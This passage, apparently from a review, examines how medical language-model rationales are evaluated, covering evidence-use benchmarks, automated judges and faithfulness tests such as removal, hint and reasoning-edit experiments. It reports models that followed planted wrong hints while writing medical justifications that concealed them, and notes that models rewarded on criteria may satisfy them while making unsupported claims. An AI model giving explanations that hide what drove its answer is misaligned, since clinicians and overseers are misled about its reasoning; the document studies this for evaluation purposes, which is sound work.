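Knowing a guideline therefore did not ensure that a model would apply it to a patient, although the levels also differ in format and scoring. In the real-world scenarios, the models earned on average 77.0% of the points for identifying the relevant information, but only 16.5% for matching it to evidence and 16.0% for recommendations.

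The score of 0.165 probably understates the models' knowledge. A response earned those points by stating the relevant rule and naming a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. The models scored higher (0.366) for applying the evidence, so they sometimes used a rule without citing it. Repeating the test with a request for sources would show how much of the gap comes from missing citations. Longer answers also scored higher, by about 0.058 per 1,000 characters in a test of two models. No physicians took the test, so there is no human score for comparison.

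ObGynLongBench, from September 2026, focuses on evidence in the patient's record. Xiang and colleagues built its 1,500 questions from the records of 976 pregnancies, removing every entry made after the decision. The 17 models were less accurate when given the full record instead of just the relevant evidence. Their average accuracy with the full record also fell as the evidence became more scattered, from 61.0% when one item was enough to 58.9% when they had to combine several items from the same period and 54.2% when the evidence was spread across the pregnancy.

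Giving the model less of the record did not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, answered 79.1% of questions correctly from the relevant evidence, 68.7% from the full record and 67.1% from that day's records alone. Xiang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the models' rationales with the correct evidence, and found that models used less of that evidence as records got longer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one of the 17 models in the benchmark, so another judge needs to confirm this result.

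When asked two questions about the same patient, most models did worse on the second if they had got the first wrong. A clinician who finds that a model has missed something in a record should therefore recheck its other answers about that patient.

### Can a language model judge the support?

Most of these results depend on automatic judges, because checking thousands of claims by hand takes too long. User satisfaction can't replace these checks, since *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction and citation quality.

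Zhao and colleagues compared their automatic grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgments about one model's answers. The grader's agreement with the physicians' majority vote was 0.930, where 1 is perfect. Each physician's agreement with a reference based on the other two averaged 0.904. Agreement was lower on whether a response had applied the evidence correctly, at 0.848 for the grader and 0.801 for the physicians. A grader's agreement with experts can't establish that the grader is correct when the experts disagree about the right verdict.

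Agreement can also vary with the system being tested. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 1 to 5 for "faithfulness", which here meant agreement with a reference answer. One clinical expert scored the same answers.

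| Version | Correlation between judge and expert | Judge's average score | Standard deviation of judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.901 | 3.7 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.882 | 4.4 | 1.08 |
| With retrieval | 0.821 | 4.5 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 0.734 | 4.6 | 0.84 |

Prabha and colleagues suggest that automatic judging may be less reliable for more complex outputs. But the scores also varied less as the answers improved, which alone can lower a correlation. Multiplying the standard deviation by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, gives a rough estimate of the variation in the judge's scores that the expert's scores don't explain. This is 0.74 points for the base model and 0.57 for the most enhanced version. So the judge may have been no further from the expert on the better answers, even though it ranked them less accurately.

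The judge's scores for invented content don't follow the same pattern either. They correlated least with the expert's scores for the fine-tuned model (0.725) and more strongly for the version that combined both methods (0.813). With only one expert, it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the judge. A developer should validate a judge on answers from the system it will monitor, and report the size of the disagreements as well as the correlation.

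### Training models to use evidence

FaithMed trains a model by rewarding good use of evidence at each step, as well as a correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria for five parts of the process: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged each step by the relevant criteria. The credit for a step was:

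credit = credit for the final answer + 0.05 × credit for the step

Both kinds of credit are relative to comparable attempts. If a correct answer gives every step a credit of 1, a step one standard deviation better than similar steps gets 1.05, and a step one standard deviation worse gets 0.95.

For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy across seven sets of medical questions was 52.5% with search alone, 56.5% after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 61.2% with FaithMed. Answer keys determined these scores, so the gain does not depend on a judge's opinion. The model's score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, but this gain is weaker evidence because the training rewarded the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims.

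*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes similar training that rewards claims supported by retrieved evidence. No verifier runs when the trained model answers a question, so users still have to check its citations.

Huang and colleagues built SEKAD, the system in the dizzy patient example. It builds a collection of explanations that each link one finding to one diagnosis, and keeps an explanation only if separate sources support it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer explanations that pass this check. A larger model then uses the collection to diagnose patients.

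SEKAD was tested on a benchmark of 511 hospital notes that physicians had annotated with findings and reasons. A language model graded the system's reasons against the physicians'. For findings the system correctly identified, SEKAD scored 76.9%, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier method. When the score also counted findings that the system missed or wrongly included, SEKAD scored 31.6%, compared with 27.3%. The paper calls this measure "faithfulness", but it measures how well the system's reasons match the physicians'.

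In a related test, removing the check against separate sources lowered the score for correctly identified findings from 73.1% to 56.8%, but lowered diagnostic accuracy only from 65.3% to 63.9%. The quality of the stated reasons can therefore change a lot with little effect on diagnostic accuracy.

### Supported statements that did not affect the answer

A source can support a claim even if the model didn't use that source to produce its answer. For example, the better quotations for Claude Opus 5's claims came from a search done after the model had finished writing. They help a reader verify the claims, but they are not evidence that the model relied on those passages.

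In the invented case, a rationale could quote the chest pain exactly from the record and cite a real guideline that links it to embolism. Yet the model would still answer "embolism" if the chest pain were deleted from the record, but would change its answer if the swollen leg, which the rationale never mentions, were deleted.

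## Testing whether a written rationale is faithful

A tester has to change the input and rerun the model to find out whether a rationale names the findings that influenced the answer. Researchers mainly use three such tests.

| Test | What the tester does | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | hides a finding that the rationale cites | that the answer depends on the finding | findings the rationale omits, and findings that matter without deciding the answer |
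| Hint | adds a suggested answer to the prompt | that the rationale omits a known influence | how faithful the rationale is without a hint |
| Concept comparison | changes each concept in the case and compares its effect with how often rationales cite it | both omitted and overstated influences | effects that appear only when several concepts change together |

The tests come from research on general questions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used biased prompts to steer models towards particular answers, and the models wrote persuasive rationales that didn't mention the bias. The same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened models' chains of thought, paraphrased them or added mistakes to them, and often got the same final answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to reasoning models and found that when the models used a hint, their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

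### Removing the findings a rationale cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave its answer with up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again.

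They edited only the question, though they describe this as removing reasoning steps. The test therefore shows whether the answer depends on the quoted words, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote about them.

Their main measure is causal density, the share of redactions that change the answer, averaged over the questions:

causal density = (1/N) × Σ (redactions that change the answer to question i / redactions tried on question i)

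N is the number of questions. A second measure, net flip, separates harmful changes from helpful ones. It is the damage rate minus the rescue rate. The damage rate is the share of redactions that make the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the share of redactions that make the answer right, among questions the model first got wrong.

| Model | Right at first | Causal density | Damage | Rescue | Net flip (95% interval) |
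|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |

(The published net flips differ by up to 0.03 from the difference between the two rates.)

Only about one redaction in ten changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues conclude from the negative net flips that removing the cited material helped more often than it harmed. They take this as likely evidence, though not proof, that the rationales were unfaithful.

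The net flips only weakly support this. The rescue rates are calculated from the 8 to 14 questions that each model first got wrong, so one question can change GPT-5's rate by as much as 12.5 percentage points. Two of the three intervals include zero.

Net flip also compares rates from groups of very different sizes. Out of 100 questions, redaction turned the equivalent of 4.6 right answers wrong for GPT-5 (5% of 92) and 2.5 wrong answers right (31% of 8). The figures are 9.5 and 2.0 for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini. Redaction therefore did more harm than good in all three models, and average accuracy fell to 90%, 78% and 84%. (The paper's text gives Claude's fall as 1 point and its table as 8. The damage and rescue rates fit the table.)

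A high rescue rate can count in favor of a rationale, because it can mean that the rationale named the finding that caused the error. If a misleading finding leads a model to the wrong answer and the model cites that finding, hiding it should correct the answer.

Some redactions also remove very little information. In one of the study's examples, a baby boy has a rare immune disorder, and the model quotes "recurrent bacterial infections". After the redaction, the question still includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections, so the answer would probably stay the same whether or not the infections influenced the model.

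### Why most removals leave the answer unchanged

Suppose the rationale in the invented case cites all three findings. The swollen leg is the only one that changes the answer when hidden, so the causal density is 1/3, although all three findings have positive Shapley values.

Suppose the model favours embolism from the start, so that every margin in the invented case is higher by 3. Each finding contributes as much as before, and the rationale is just as faithful. But removing any one finding no longer changes the answer, so the causal density falls to 0. Causal density therefore depends on the size of the answer's lead as well as on whether the cited findings matter.

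In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models for the key concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions, then removed each concept from the question. Removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. The share was 21.2% for right answers and 39.8% for wrong ones, a difference they call the correctness paradox. It was also lower when a model gave the same answer consistently over repeated runs. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. That may be so, but right and consistent answers also tend to have large margins over the alternatives, so removing one finding seldom changes them.

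A removal test also needs a measure of how often the answer changes for no clinical reason. Bolla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times while keeping the clinical details, which gives a rough comparison.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
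| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

For the last three models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had identified as important. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters far more of the text and may lose a detail, but some of the 23.3% is probably noise. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts counted as causal are "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". These are the model's own conclusions and do not appear in the printed case summary, so removing them may have barely changed the question.

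Two controls would make the test more informative. Asking the unaltered question again measures how often the answer changes by chance. Removing findings that the rationale does not cite provides a comparison, since removing cited findings should change the answer more often if the rationale is faithful.

A tester can also look for effects smaller than a change in the answer letter, either in the margin or in the answers to repeated prompts. Hiding the chest pain in the invented case would reduce the share of replies that name embolism from 94% to 69%. A tester would usually miss that change with one reply to each prompt, but 50 replies to each would be enough to detect it.

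### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the tester knows what influenced the answer because they added it to the question. Afolabi and colleagues appended a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions, using a correct hint in one version and a wrong one in the other. They asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Rationale acknowledged the wrong hint |
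|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

This is much stronger evidence of unfaithful rationales than the removal test provides. The hint was the only difference between the prompts, most of the answers changed, and two of the models justified their new answers without mentioning the hint.

Claude chose the hinted answer in 80% of cases whether or not it acknowledged the hint. About 41 of its 80 hinted answers came with an acknowledgement that could have warned a careful reader, and 39 did not.

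Claude acknowledged none of the 100 hints that pointed to the correct answer. Most of these omissions matter little, because Claude would have answered 89 of the questions correctly without the hint. In the other 11, the hint changed Claude's answer from wrong to right, but Claude presented the new answer as the result of medical reasoning.

The researchers detected acknowledgements with a program that searched for phrases such as "based on the hint". The program would miss a rationale that referred to "the answer you gave", so they treat their acknowledgement rates as lower bounds. Following the hint is not unreasonable, since the prompt stated it as fact, but a faithful explanation would mention it. A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could influence a clinical model in the same way. If the model gives that diagnosis because of the letter but cites only the symptoms, the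 clinician may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested a subtler influence by putting three solved examples before each question, all with B as the correct option. In the test question, B was wrong, and the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time. None of their rationales mentioned position, but position had so little effect that there was nothing to disclose. Leaving out a factor is unfaithful only if that factor affected the answer, so researchers have to show that a hint had an effect before they count its omission as unfaithful.

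#### Hints from different sources

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of hint, including a user's suggestion, an appeal to guidelines, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each type had two versions that favored different options. Together with a no-hint version of each question, this made about 27,000 prompts.

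The paper measures faithfulness by how often a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, considering only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option. The choice of denominator can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model switches on 40% of questions and acknowledges the hint in half of those cases, while another switches on 10% and always acknowledges it. The second model scores higher as a share of switches (100% against 50%) but lower as a share of all questions (10% against 20%). The paper's formula divides by all questions, but its charts are labelled "conditional probability", which matches the share of switches.

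Results varied widely with the type of hint. Acknowledgement averaged below 10% both for hints hidden in structured data and for references to the model's earlier answer, though the latter seldom changed the final answer. Hints that appealed to guidelines did little to reduce either acknowledgement or the models' resistance to misleading hints. A model's score on one type of hint is therefore a poor guide to its behavior with another.

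Models also differed in how often they acknowledged the hints they followed. GPT-4o did so roughly 20% to 30% of the time, while QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, reached up to 84%. Without hints, GPT-4o was more accurate than QwQ-32B, at 82.8% against 78.2%. Ji and colleagues describe a general trade-off between accuracy and safety, based on a correlation of −0.53 across seven models. That is too few models to rule out chance, and their accuracies all lie within five points of each other.

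### Comparing a concept's effect with its stated role

Adding hints to a case can reveal only whether the rationale omits those hints. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for the information already in the case. It scores each concept on how much it affects the answer and how often the rationales present it as a reason.

A helper model, GPT-4o, first lists the concepts in a question, such as the patient's vital signs. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same. The tester collects 50 replies to each version and measures how far the distribution of answers has moved:

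effect of a concept = Σ q(y) × log[ q(y) / p(y) ]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y for the original question, q(y) is its probability for the edited one, and the sum runs over all the answers. The effect is 0 if the edit doesn't change any of these probabilities. If a concept has several edited versions, the method averages their effects.

A concept's stated role is the share of rationales that treat it as an influence on the answer. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between its concepts' effects and their stated roles. A score of 1 means the rationales cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite the ones with smaller effects.

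In the invented case, the effect of removing a finding is 0.31 for the chest pain, 0.91 for the swollen leg and 0.005 for the absence of fever. To keep the example simple, we count only the rationales for the full case.

| Findings that every rationale cites | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| pain and no fever | −0.94 |
| pain and swollen leg | 0.76 |
| swollen leg only | 0.94 |
| all three | undefined |

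The score detects the misleading rationale that omits the leg, a finding that a removal test limited to cited findings would never check. But the rationale that cites only the leg scores higher than the more complete one, because the effect of the pain is below the average of the three. And if every rationale cites everything, the stated roles don't vary, so the correlation can't be calculated. Readers should therefore look at the two numbers for each concept as well as the final score.

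#### Results on MedQA

Matton and colleagues applied the test to 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. They only removed concepts, because it is hard to judge how much a small change in a clinical value matters. Each question had too few concepts for reliable separate estimates, so they used a statistical model that pools information across questions.

The scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 90% intervals were wide, for example 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, so the order of the models is uncertain. All three intervals lie above zero, which suggests that the rationales contained some information about what influenced the answers.

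One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses fluids and food. For Claude, her mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") had the largest effect of any concept, 0.32, but none of the rationales mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs and 96% mentioned her refusal of treatment, although those effects were only 0.07 and 0.10. Claude's score for this question was −0.27, but the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22. The individual numbers are more useful than the score here because a developer can see from them which finding the rationales leave out.

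The test requires many replies: a case with eight concepts needs 450, even if each concept has only one edited version. The helper model sometimes makes mistakes in its edits. Overlapping findings, which also cause problems for leave-one-out scores, can make a rationale that cites them look unfaithful.

#### Do prompting and training make a difference?

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used the same score to look for ways to make rationales more faithful. They varied the examples in the prompt, the prompting style and the models' training, and tested each setting on 20 MedQA questions.

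| Setting | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, 10 examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Answer first, explanation afterwards | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Concepts masked until the model asks for them | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The masked setting resembles evidence-first prompting. The model sees placeholders instead of the key concepts, chooses which ones to reveal, and answers from those alone. This limits what can influence the answer, which should make the rationale more faithful. McMillan and colleagues report that masking generally produced more faithful rationales than explaining after the answer, but this holds only for GPT-4.1-mini. In Llama 3 70B, masking also reduced accuracy from 78% to 61%.

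The smallest model got the highest score in the table when it wrote its explanation after answering. Such an explanation can't have influenced the answer, but it can still correctly describe what did, which is all this faithfulness score measures.

Training models to follow instructions had a more consistent effect. Versions of Llama with this training scored 0.22 and 0.29, compared with 0.08 and 0.02 for versions without it. McMillan and colleagues caution that the untrained versions wrote confusing text and reacted erratically to edits, which may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

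All of these differences are uncertain, because the 90% intervals overlap heavily and include zero for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt tested on MedQA. The observation that less accurate models had more faithful rationales is uncertain for the same reason. The study supports measuring faithfulness again after changing a prompt, but it doesn't justify preferring a particular prompt.

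### Editing the reasoning itself

To learn whether a model uses its written reasoning, a tester has to change the reasoning and keep the question the same. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* reports this test for 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The researchers cut the chain-of-thought short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted filler, then let the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero.

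This suggests that the models seldom needed the chain, but the question was still in the prompt, so a model could work out the answer again. Accuracy can also stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse.

The same study also edited the questions, for example by negating a symptom, swapping the patient's age or changing "acute" to "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the new chain did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, when asked about preventing chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers were mostly appropriate. The chains' failure to mention the edits does suggest a problem, but this evidence is ambiguous because a sound rationale need not mention an age that makes no difference.

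The researchers call a chain of reasoning decorative if it does not drive the answer, and unfaithful if it misdescribes what did. A chain can be decorative but still faithful. For example, a model might diagnose an embolism directly from the swollen leg and then write that the leg was the reason for the diagnosis.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding edit on two models that answer questions about medical images. They changed one clinical detail in the model's own reasoning, such as left to right or present to absent, so that the reasoning implied a different answer, and checked whether the model gave that answer. In one version, they put the altered text in the prompt as "Evidence". In the other, they put it where the model's own reasoning would be and made the model answer immediately.

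| Model | Followed the edit, shown as evidence | Followed the edit, placed as its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

When the reasoning appeared as evidence, paraphrasing it without changing its content altered only 1.7% and 2.8% of the models' answers, so the models were responding to the clinical detail. Both models used their written reasoning most of the time, according to the stronger version of the test.

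The LLaVA-Med result shows how much the verdict can depend on the method. A tester who used only the first version would conclude that the model's reasoning had little effect on its answers. When Bhowal and colleagues labeled the text "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med followed it even less often, in 16.0% of cases, compared with 34.3% for the neutral label without an instruction to trust the text. Telling a model that it wrote something evidently does not have the same effect as placing the text in its reasoning.

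The results from Bhowal and colleagues look more favorable to written reasoning than those of the 14-model audit, but the tests differed. Bhowal and colleagues always edited the reasoning to imply a new answer and had the models answer immediately, while many of the audit's edits implied no particular answer and its models could continue reasoning. A model may follow its written reasoning when it has to answer immediately, yet still be able to recover from errors in that reasoning when it can continue.

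### Changing the image or the answer options

*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tests rationales about chest X-rays with a method similar to a hint test. The researchers added misleading or revealing cues to the text or the image, such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a box drawn on the X-ray. They then examined whether six models' explanations attributed the answer to the cue and whether the explanations were clinically sound.

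Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, even though some open models answered just as accurately. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. Even when an explanation mentioned a cue, the X-ray did not always support the rest of it.

A simpler check is to replace the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer. Four systems that did use the image still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had originally got right. Another system answered "yes" whatever the image showed. If such a system explains its "yes" by describing a shadow in the lung, the shadow can't be the reason for the answer, even if the X-ray does show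 one.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. A model that works out the right treatment from the findings should notice that that treatment is missing from the list.

All six models became less accurate, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the least, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns. But the new version is also harder, because the model must reject every specific option instead of choosing the best one. The study did not measure how much accuracy people would lose, and it did not examine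 the rationales. Its results do show that a rationale leading neatly to a familiar option is weak evidence that the model could have reached the same conclusion without seeing that option.

### Can an incomplete rationale still be useful?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Afolabi and colleagues' hint test supports the claim that rationales are not sufficient. GPT-5 and Gemini gave medical reasons for answers that a line in the prompt had supplied, and their rationales did not reveal the source.

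Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests count incomplete rationales as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out some of the many interacting influences in a model's computation. On questions that require several steps of reasoning, many of the rationales that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests, more than half of them in some models. Rationales also mentioned hints much more often when models had a larger reasoning budget. Zaman and Srivastava recommend combining hint tests with others, including tests that corrupt the reasoning.

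One omission doesn't make the rest of a rationale false, but some omissions matter more than others. In the invented case, a rationale loses little by leaving out the absence of fever, but leaving out the swollen leg hides the finding that decided the answer. The wrong hints in Afolabi and colleagues' study changed 72% to 82% of the answers, so leaving them out is as serious as leaving out the swollen leg, and calling such a rationale incomplete doesn't make it safer to act on.

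A rationale is more useful when treated as a list of claims to test. If it cites the patient's swollen leg but omits their age, a tester can hide the swelling and check whether the margin falls, then change the age and check whether the margin stays the same. Matton and colleagues' positive scores suggest that cited findings are better to test first than random ones, but not that the list is complete.

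When a developer returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, evaluators can still test the rationale by removing the findings it cites, because this test requires only those findings and the answer. The result of a hint test is less certain, since the summary may omit an acknowledgement of the hint that the full reasoning contained. Tests that edit the reasoning can't be run, because they require the full text.

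## Judging explanations against expert knowledge

A perturbation test can show that a rationale names the findings behind an answer, but not that the medical reasoning is correct. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" because it treats a swollen leg as a sign of lung infection. A rationale that includes this reasoning is faithful but medically wrong. To find such errors, evaluators either ask experts to rate the rationale or compare it with one that experts wrote.

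### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first chooses a standard to judge the explanation against. A guideline suits questions with one recommended answer, such as which drug to try first, but it seldom covers the details of an individual case. A reference rationale covers those details because experts write it for the same case. But a case may have several good explanations, and a model can lose credit for a sound reason that the experts left out. A panel of experts can accept any sound reason, but its members may disagree and their time is expensive.

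Next, the evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria that describes what earns each score. For the invented case of the breathless patient, raters might use the rubric to check whether the stated findings are in the record, whether each one favors the diagnosis the rationale claims it does, and whether the rationale omits a finding that could change the decision. Raters can check for omissions only if they see the whole case.

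R-IDEA is a rubric for the notes doctors write when they admit a patient. It gives up to 10 points across four parts: an interpretive summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one, and an explanation of the alternatives. A rationale for the invented patient would earn credit for saying why the findings favor embolism, and more for saying why pneumonia is less likely.

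Educators design such rubrics for people, and many reward professional vocabulary. *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students’ clinical reasoning*, a review of assessment methods, found 21 studies that evaluated how learners used key concepts and professional terms. A student who uses the right terms has probably learned which features of a case matter. Language models use these terms whether or not their reasoning is sound, so a model's score is weaker evidence of how well it reasons.

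The raters should not know which model or prompt produced a rationale, and each should see the rationales in a different random order. Practicing on a few cases helps them interpret the rubric the same way. They then score the rationales separately, and the evaluator calculates their agreement before anyone discusses the results. The raters or another expert then resolve the disagreements. If two answers are defensible, the final standard should accept both.

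### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters can agree often by chance, especially if they accept almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less. In this invented example, two raters accept or reject 100 rationales from each of two sets.

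| | Mixed set | Mostly good set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first rater accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 40 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the mostly good set, each rater accepts 90% of the rationales, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Observed agreement is the same in both sets, but kappa differs greatly.

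The low kappa is a reason for concern if the purpose is to find bad rationales, because the raters never reject the same rationale. It doesn't show that they would disagree about a more varied set, so an evaluator should report the raw counts as well as kappa.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items.

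### Comparing rationales with expert explanations

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected two sets of questions with expert explanations. JAMA Clinical Challenge has 1,524 difficult real cases from medical journals, and Medbullets has 308 questions in the style of the later stages of the US licensing examination. The researchers told seven models the correct answer to each question and asked them to explain why it was best.

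They then scored the explanations automatically, mostly by similarity to the expert text. Some of the results were clearly wrong. MedAlpaca, a small medical model, ranked highest on one measure of consistency with the question because its invalid explanations repeated parts of the question. On a measure of shared wording, GPT-3.5's explanations for Medbullets scored slightly higher than GPT-4's (0.332 against 0.312), although GPT-4 was much better at answering the questions.

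People with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare also rated the explanations for 30 Medbullets questions. They scored GPT-4 higher than PaLM 2 on completeness (3.35 against 2.67), with much smaller differences in correctness and relevance. GPT-4 also scored higher on most of the automatic measures. But the automatic scores for GPT-4's individual explanations did not correlate with the human scores.

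The study had only 30 explanations, so it could easily have missed a weak correlation. But a weak correlation wouldn't help much in finding the bad explanations, so similarity to a reference rationale is better suited to comparing whole systems.

#### Matching separate reasons

A reference can instead list separate reasons, which are easier to match than whole paragraphs. *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) provides such a reference for 570 clinical notes from published medical exercises. Clinicians annotated the reasons for each possible diagnosis. On average, a note has 4.6 diagnoses and 14.5 reasons.

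The researchers used the notes to test a system called Dual-Inf. One step proposes diagnoses from the patient's findings, and another lists the findings typical of each proposed diagnosis. An examining step compares both lists with the note and sends weakly supported diagnoses back for another attempt. For the invented patient, the second step might list leg swelling as common in embolism, and the system would then check the case for swelling.

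With GPT-4 as the underlying model, Dual-Inf scored 0.446 for agreement with the clinicians' reasons, while the best chain-of-thought method, which combines several attempts, scored 0.334. GPT-4o judged whether the reasons matched. Clinicians also rated explanations for 100 random notes on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave Dual-Inf a 3 or 4 for completeness on 59 notes, compared with 22 for the chain-of-thought method.

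A separate count of errors is less convincing. In 100 notes, Dual-Inf made about 8 factual errors and the chain-of-thought method made 17, but the researchers had chosen notes that the chain-of-thought method explained incorrectly, which makes almost any alternative look better.

The second step also shows why a good match to a reference does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Recalling the textbook signs of a disease helps a system list the reasons experts would list, whether or not those signs led it to propose the disease.

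### Asking specialists to rate the rationales

*Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) followed most of the procedure above. DeepSeek-R1 wrote rationales for 200 fertility patients using three prompts. Two senior physicians practiced on ten cases together, then separately scored every rationale from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt produced it. GPT-4o scored the same rationales using the same criteria.

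| Examples in the prompt | Physicians: logic and clarity | Physicians: use of key information | Physicians: clinical accuracy | GPT-4o: clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Five random ones with brief reasoning | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Six selected ones with detailed reasoning | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 | 3.98 |

The physicians clearly preferred the rationales from the prompt with selected examples. Liu and colleagues credit the variety and depth of those examples, but the two changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

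The physicians also caught errors that took specialist knowledge to spot. One couple needed genetic testing of their embryos. When given no examples or random ones, the model wrote that conventional fertilization would be enough because the man's semen was normal. But the test requires injecting a single sperm into each egg, to keep stray DNA out of the sample.

The evidence that the physicians agreed with each other is weaker. Their scores were within one point of each other at least 88% of the time on every criterion. The researchers emphasize this figure because kappa can be misleadingly low when scores cluster. But most scores were 4 or 5, and two raters who chose between 4 and 5 at random would always be within one point.

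In this study, as in Chen and colleagues', the model explained an answer it had not chosen. The researchers gave the model the physicians' treatment plan and asked for reasoning that led to that plan. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can justify a decision experts have already made.

#### One specialist can decide the result

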